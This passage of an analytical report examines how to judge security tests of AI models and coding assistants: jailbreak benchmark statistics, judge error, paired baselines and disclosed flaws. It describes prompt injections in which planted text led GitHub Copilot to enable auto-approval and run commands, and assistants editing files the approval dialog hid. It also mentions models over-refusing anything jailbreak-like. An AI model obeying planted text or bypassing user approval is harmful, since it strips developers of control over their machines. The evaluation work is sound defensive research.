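People do plant such text. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found more than 12,000 injections, or about one per 100,000 addresses. They also cite Google's finding that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. These figures are good evidence that attackers exist, but they don't show how often an assistant encounters their text, since assistants don't visit pages at random.

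There is also some evidence that attackers can write to the places where testers plant instructions. *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (Coker, 2026) describes a criminal group whose credential-stealing software drops or alters files in the hidden project folders that coding assistants use. AIShellJack planted its instructions in similar project files. But according to Google's researchers, the criminal group used those folders to avoid detection, so the case doesn't show that attackers were instructing the assistant.

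### Whether the response breaks a stated property

A tester who decides what counts as a failure after seeing the responses can make almost any product look insecure. Stating the required security property before testing prevents this, though organisations may still choose different properties. The shop's bot broke the shop's rule by revealing its confidential instructions, but Microsoft's severity classification for AI systems doesn't treat extracting a system prompt as a vulnerability.

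The MLCommons benchmark gives each response two scores from 0 to 2, then uses rules in a separate document to decide whether the response is a violation. Legitimisation measures how far the response treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable, and enablement measures how much it helps someone carry it out. For most hazards, a 2 on either scale is a violation. A response can therefore be a violation without containing anything useful to an attacker, for example by endorsing a crime. Someone testing whether a model helps with cyberattacks would probably care more about the enablement score.

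Nine reviewers tested the scheme by scoring the same 40 responses. Their reliability was 0.88 for the final verdict but only 0.54 for legitimisation and 0.63 for enablement, so they agreed much more on whether a response was unsafe than on the reasons.

### Finding the cause with paired prompts

To show that a jailbreak caused a failure, a tester must rule out the possibility that the model would have answered the plain request too. Version 1.0 of the MLCommons benchmark, from October 2026, addresses this by sending every request both with and without the jailbreak. The benchmark covers general harms, such as violent crime and hate speech, rather than security failures in code, so it is useful here for its method.

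To choose the 264 seed prompts, Maple and colleagues ran a public set of about 12,000 prompts on 12 models and kept those that drew an unsafe response from at least two. Within each of 11 hazards, they ranked the remaining prompts by how many models had responded safely and took the top 75. Two people then picked 24 per hazard, preferring short, direct requests that would be easy to transform. The procedure favours requests that most models refuse, because a jailbreak has to overcome a refusal.

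They sent the seeds to eight open-weight models, first plain and then transformed by jailbreak attacks, with the same settings for both. The resilience gap is the unsafe rate under attack minus the unsafe rate for the plain seeds. Across all models and the 11 attacks analysed, the unsafe rate rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. The table shows six of the hazards.

| Hazard | Unsafe, plain (%) | Unsafe, under attack (%) | Gap (points) |
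|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56 | 16.67 | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65 | 17.85 | 14.20 |
| Intellectual property | 14.06 | 22.66 | 8.60 |
| Hate | 17.71 | 21.79 | 4.08 |
| Privacy | 17.71 | 20.60 | 2.89 |
| Sexual content | 20.31 | 17.67 | −2.64 |
| All eleven | 11.08 | 18.65 | 7.57 |

Compared with the plain seeds, the attacks changed the results very little for privacy and a great deal for violent crime. Without that comparison, privacy would look more vulnerable to jailbreaks, at 20.60% against 16.67% for violent crime.

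The gap is a net figure. If $b$ is the share of pairs in which the attack turned a safe response into an unsafe one, and $c$ is the share in which it did the reverse, then

$$\text{gap}=b-c$$

If an attack turned safe responses unsafe in 10% of the pairs and unsafe responses safe in another 10%, the gap would be zero, even though the attack changed the result in a fifth of the pairs. The published results include the gap but not $b$ and $c$. This hardly matters for violent crimes, because only 1.56% of the plain responses were unsafe. That is the most $c$ can be, so $b$ must be between 15.11% and 16.67%. The omission matters more for sexual content, where $b$ could be anything from zero to 17.67%.

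The averages also combine attacks with very different success rates. Role-play and template attacks produced unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, and attacks that wrap the request in a structured format did so 32.8% of the time. The rates for encoding, direct override and the two perturbation categories were between 12.0% and 14.9%, barely above the rate for plain seeds.

### Three models that did better under attack

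Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than to the plain seeds, and the rate for GPT-OSS 120B rose by only 3.3 points. The rates for the three small models rose by about 21 points on average. If the overall figure of 7.57 points weights the models equally, the average change for the five large models must be about −0.5 points, so the overall figure describes neither group well.

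Maple and colleagues call the difference between small and large models preliminary, and it depends on their choice of cutoff. Gemma 4 31B is at the cutoff of 31 billion parameters, and counting it as a small model would bring the small-model average below 16 points.

They offer several explanations for the negative and near-zero gaps, and their results can't tell them apart:

- The model may not have understood the transformed request, in which case a harmless response says nothing about its safety.
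- The model may have answered in a disguised form that the judge couldn't decode.
- The model may have recognised the jailbreak and refused because of its form, whatever it was asking for.
- The model may really be robust, or the settings for generating text may have affected the result.

Harmless requests could help show why a model doesn't comply with an encoded harmful request. Suppose a tester encodes "What is 7 × 8?" in the same way as the harmful seeds. If the model replies with nonsense, it probably can't read the encoding. If it refuses, it is reacting to the encoding itself. If it answers 56 but refuses the encoded harmful request, that looks much more like real robustness. Maple and colleagues say they may test separately for refusals triggered by the jailbreak and those triggered by the hazard.

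This distinction also matters to users, because a model that refuses anything resembling a jailbreak would get a good resilience gap but might turn away someone who pastes in an encoded file for an innocent reason. Maple and colleagues therefore recommend reading safety scores together with capability scores, since a system that does nothing would get a perfect safety score.

### What the judge's errors do to the gap

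The benchmark uses a group of language models as its judge. Compared with human labels, the judge marked 16.4% of unsafe responses as safe and 37.9% of safe responses as unsafe. Maple and colleagues tuned it to miss few unsafe responses, which tends to cause more false alarms. They say its error rates are still above their target.

The 37.9% can't apply to the benchmark as a whole. A judge with those error rates would flag at least 37.9% of any set of responses, even if every one was safe, but this judge flagged only 18.65% under attack and 11.08% without one. The standard correction for a judge's errors would give a true rate under attack of

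$$\frac{0.1865-0.379}{0.836-0.379}\approx-0.42$$

which is impossible. The likeliest explanation is that the labelled responses were harder to judge than the benchmark's own. There were 859 of them, from 15 seeds, 10 attacks and 12 models, and none came from two attacks that Maple and colleagues added later. After the first 40, a single reviewer labelled the rest. Maple and colleagues also used this set to choose the judge, so its error rates could be somewhat worse on new responses of the same kind.

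The correction therefore can't recover the true rates, and the pairs help only if the judge makes the same mistakes in both conditions. Maple and colleagues say that responses to attacked prompts are harder to judge. Suppose 5% of responses were truly unsafe both with and without an attack, and the judge caught the same share of them each time. A false alarm rate eight points higher under attack would then create the entire 7.57-point gap. Such a difference in false alarms can't easily explain the gap of about 21 points for the small models, but it could explain several of the smaller gaps. Measuring the judge's error rates separately for plain and attacked responses would resolve much of this uncertainty.

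The judge's errors may also have influenced the choice of seeds. If it wrongly flagged 5% of safe responses during screening, a seed that all 12 models had handled safely would still have had a 12% chance of getting at least two flags. The reviewers made sure that the final seeds asked for something harmful, but some may have passed the screening without drawing an unsafe response.

### Where a paired baseline doesn't fit

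Testers can measure a jailbreak's effect by comparing the model's responses to a harmful request with and without the jailbreak. This comparison does not work when a model writes vulnerable code in answer to an ordinary request, because the request contains no attack to remove. For example, a developer might ask for a function that looks up a user by name. If the model writes insecure code in 40% of its responses, the failure rate is 40%, and subtracting that as a baseline would reduce the measured rate to zero.

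A tester could write a second version of the request, perhaps with a reminder about security, but comparing the two would measure only the effect of the reminder. A model that wrote insecure code 40% of the time with or without the reminder would show no difference between the two versions, but it would still be a poor choice for writing code.

The right comparison depends on what the tester says caused the failure.

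| Claim | Comparison |
|---|---|
| A jailbreak technique got the model to help | The same harmful request without the technique |
| Planted text made the agent act | The same task and document without the planted text |
| Insecure surrounding code made the model's code worse | The same request in a file with secure code |
| The model writes insecure code when asked for ordinary functions | No paired prompt; other models or human programmers doing the same tasks |

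Pearce and colleagues' experiment with the extra database function fits the third row. Only the surrounding code changed between the two versions, and 18 completions per version were enough because nearly all were vulnerable in one version and none were in the other.

When testing planted text, it is easy to forget to run the same task without it. An agent that lists a project's files during almost every task would seem to obey any planted instruction to list them. AIShellJack's command matching could produce such false positives for actions that developers often need, though probably not for more unusual ones.

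### From a test to a deployed product

Many tests examine a model alone or with its protections off, so a vendor can object that the finished product would have stopped the attack. Maple and colleagues themselves expect systems with added safeguards to do better than bare models. Disclosed flaws in real products best answer this objection because the vendor has usually confirmed them.

The public register of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) gives each known flaw in a particular product its own number, whereas CWE lists general kinds of mistake. CVE-2025-53773, for example, is a flaw in GitHub Copilot. Maloyan and Namiot explain that text planted in material a developer asked Copilot to read could lead it to change its own settings and then run commands without asking. Microsoft fixed this in August 2025 by requiring the user to switch on automatic approval explicitly.

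In the affected versions, the flaw might have let an attacker turn on automatic approval. This addresses one criticism of AIShellJack, which assumed that the developer had already turned it on. In the official record, *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), Microsoft rates the severity at 7.8 out of 10 and states that an attack requires some action by the user. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency rated the possible technical impact as total but listed no known exploitation as of the day after publication. The record therefore confirms that the flaw existed in a product people were using, but not that it had harmed anyone.

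It also classifies the flaw as CWE-77, command injection, based on what went wrong in the software. A tester using PIAtlas would classify the same attack by how the planted text was written. Because the categories don't correspond, anyone comparing test results with disclosed flaws has to match them by what happened.

In a later case, vendors disagreed about what they have to defend against. *GhostApproval*, a July 2026 report by the security company Wiz, described a flaw in six coding assistants. A malicious project could get the assistant to change a file elsewhere on the developer's computer, and in several of the products the approval dialog named only a harmless-looking file inside the project. Two products wrote the change before the user could reject it, and one never asked for approval.

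Amazon, Google and Cursor fixed the flaw about three months after Wiz reported it. Mascellino (2026), in *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants*, reports that Augment and Windsurf acknowledged the reports but had not released a fix when the article was published. Anthropic replied that the scenario was "outside our current threat model", because the user had confirmed they trusted the folder and then approved the edit. Wiz counters that approval means little when the dialog hides what the user is approving.

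Wiz's argument seems stronger to the extent that the dialog is meant to protect the user, though a developer who trusts a stranger's project bears some responsibility. Anthropic later said it had shipped a warning about such files in version 2.1.32 on 5 February 2026, nine days before Wiz's report. Wiz lists the later version 2.1.42 as affected, so the two accounts don't fully agree.

GhostApproval also shows that testing the model alone can miss a security failure. In some of the products, the model's reasoning had identified the real destination of the edit, but the dialog did not show it to the user. A tester reading only the model's text might have concluded that the assistant understood the danger. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* says there is no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw outside research.

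Some flaws in coding assistants don't involve a prompt. Researchers disclosed one in September 2026, which The Information covered in *Same Flaw Found in Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot*. Trent (2026) explains in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* that the agents requested a particular reviewed version of a plug-in but never checked that the code they received matched it. No set of test prompts would have found this, even one that covered an entire prompt taxonomy.

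### Whether anyone is worse off

A failure that survives the safeguards may still have no serious consequence. Microsoft's classification gives its top two ratings for prompt injection only to attacks that steal another user's data or perform privileged actions on their behalf. Such an attack is rated critical if it requires no action from the victim and important if it does. The planted arithmetic note would get neither rating. Under its bounty rules as of December 2024, Microsoft typically paid nothing for injections that affected only the attacker.

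When a model helps with an attack, it matters whether the attacker could have got the same help elsewhere. The March 2025 version of Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* excluded harm that was already possible with other tools, for example when a model answered a harmful question whose answer was online. Microsoft considers whether the content significantly reduces the effort, expertise or resources needed to do harm.

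Vendors also exclude some problems for practical reasons, and such an exclusion doesn't show that a failure is harmless. SecurityWeek reports that Google's bounty programme for AI flaws, announced in October 2025, doesn't cover prompt injections, jailbreaks or alignment issues, though Google still encourages people to report them. Google considers a bounty the wrong format for problems with content.

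The incidents of 2026 show that criminals get useful work out of coding tools. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) describes attackers who broke into a cloud system and then used an AI coding chatbot in a mass credential theft campaign that took less than six hours. Coker adds that they used the chatbot and a set of agent instructions to build a multi-agent framework, which planned and carried out the campaign.

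This makes it harder to dismiss a model's help with attacks as theoretical. But neither account covers whether the chatbot refused any requests, whether the attackers needed a jailbreak, or how long the campaign would have taken without AI, so we can't tell from the incident how much harm better refusals would have prevented.

The evidence of consequences differs between the three kinds of security failure. For planted instructions, vendors have confirmed flaws in their products. Damianakis and Psounis cite one in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could leak data without the user clicking on anything. For help with attacks, there are incidents but little evidence about what the model's help added. None of these cases involves the third kind, vulnerable code that an assistant wrote for an honest developer. To establish consequences there, someone has to trace the code into a finished application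 and show that an attacker can reach it.

### Whether it holds for other prompts

Test prompts are nearly always a convenience sample, so a result may depend on a few of them. The MLCommons benchmark has 24 seeds for each hazard, so each seed makes up 4.2% of the hazard's plain requests. Replacing one seed that every model handles safely with one that every model fails would move the plain rate by 4.2 points. The gaps for hate, privacy and sexual content are smaller than that, but those for violent crimes and weapons are more than three times as large, so a few unusual seeds are unlikely to account for them.

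Individual models have a similar problem. If a model's unsafe rate is 11% on 264 seeds, the margin of error on that rate alone is nearly four points, assuming the seeds are independent. A gap of 3.3 points, like GPT-OSS 120B's, could easily be noise.

The choice of models also limits what the results can show. Maple and colleagues selected popular open-weight chat models by their downloads over the previous month, with at most one per developer in each size class. This transparent rule stops testers from picking models that suit their argument. But it excludes closed models, including those behind many coding assistants, so we can infer little about them from the results.

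Repeating a test with new material is the most direct way to answer the objection. JBDistill did this with a second set of jailbreak prompts, and its ranking of models mostly held. The MLCommons results are harder to compare over time. The average gap fell from 19.8 points in version 0.5 to 7.57 in version 1.0, but Maple and colleagues warn against reading this as an improvement in safety, because the models, seeds, attacks and judge had all changed. The gap for the small models in version 1.0 was close to the older figure, which suggests that much of the fall may be due to the large models in the new panel.

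A flaw can also generalise across products. Wiz found the problem behind GhostApproval in one assistant, suspected others shared it, and found a variation of it in all six it tested. This shows that the mistake wasn't limited to one developer, and it gives developers of other assistants a specific flaw to check for. Because Wiz chose well-known products instead of a random sample, the result can't be used to estimate how common the flaw is among coding assistants in general.
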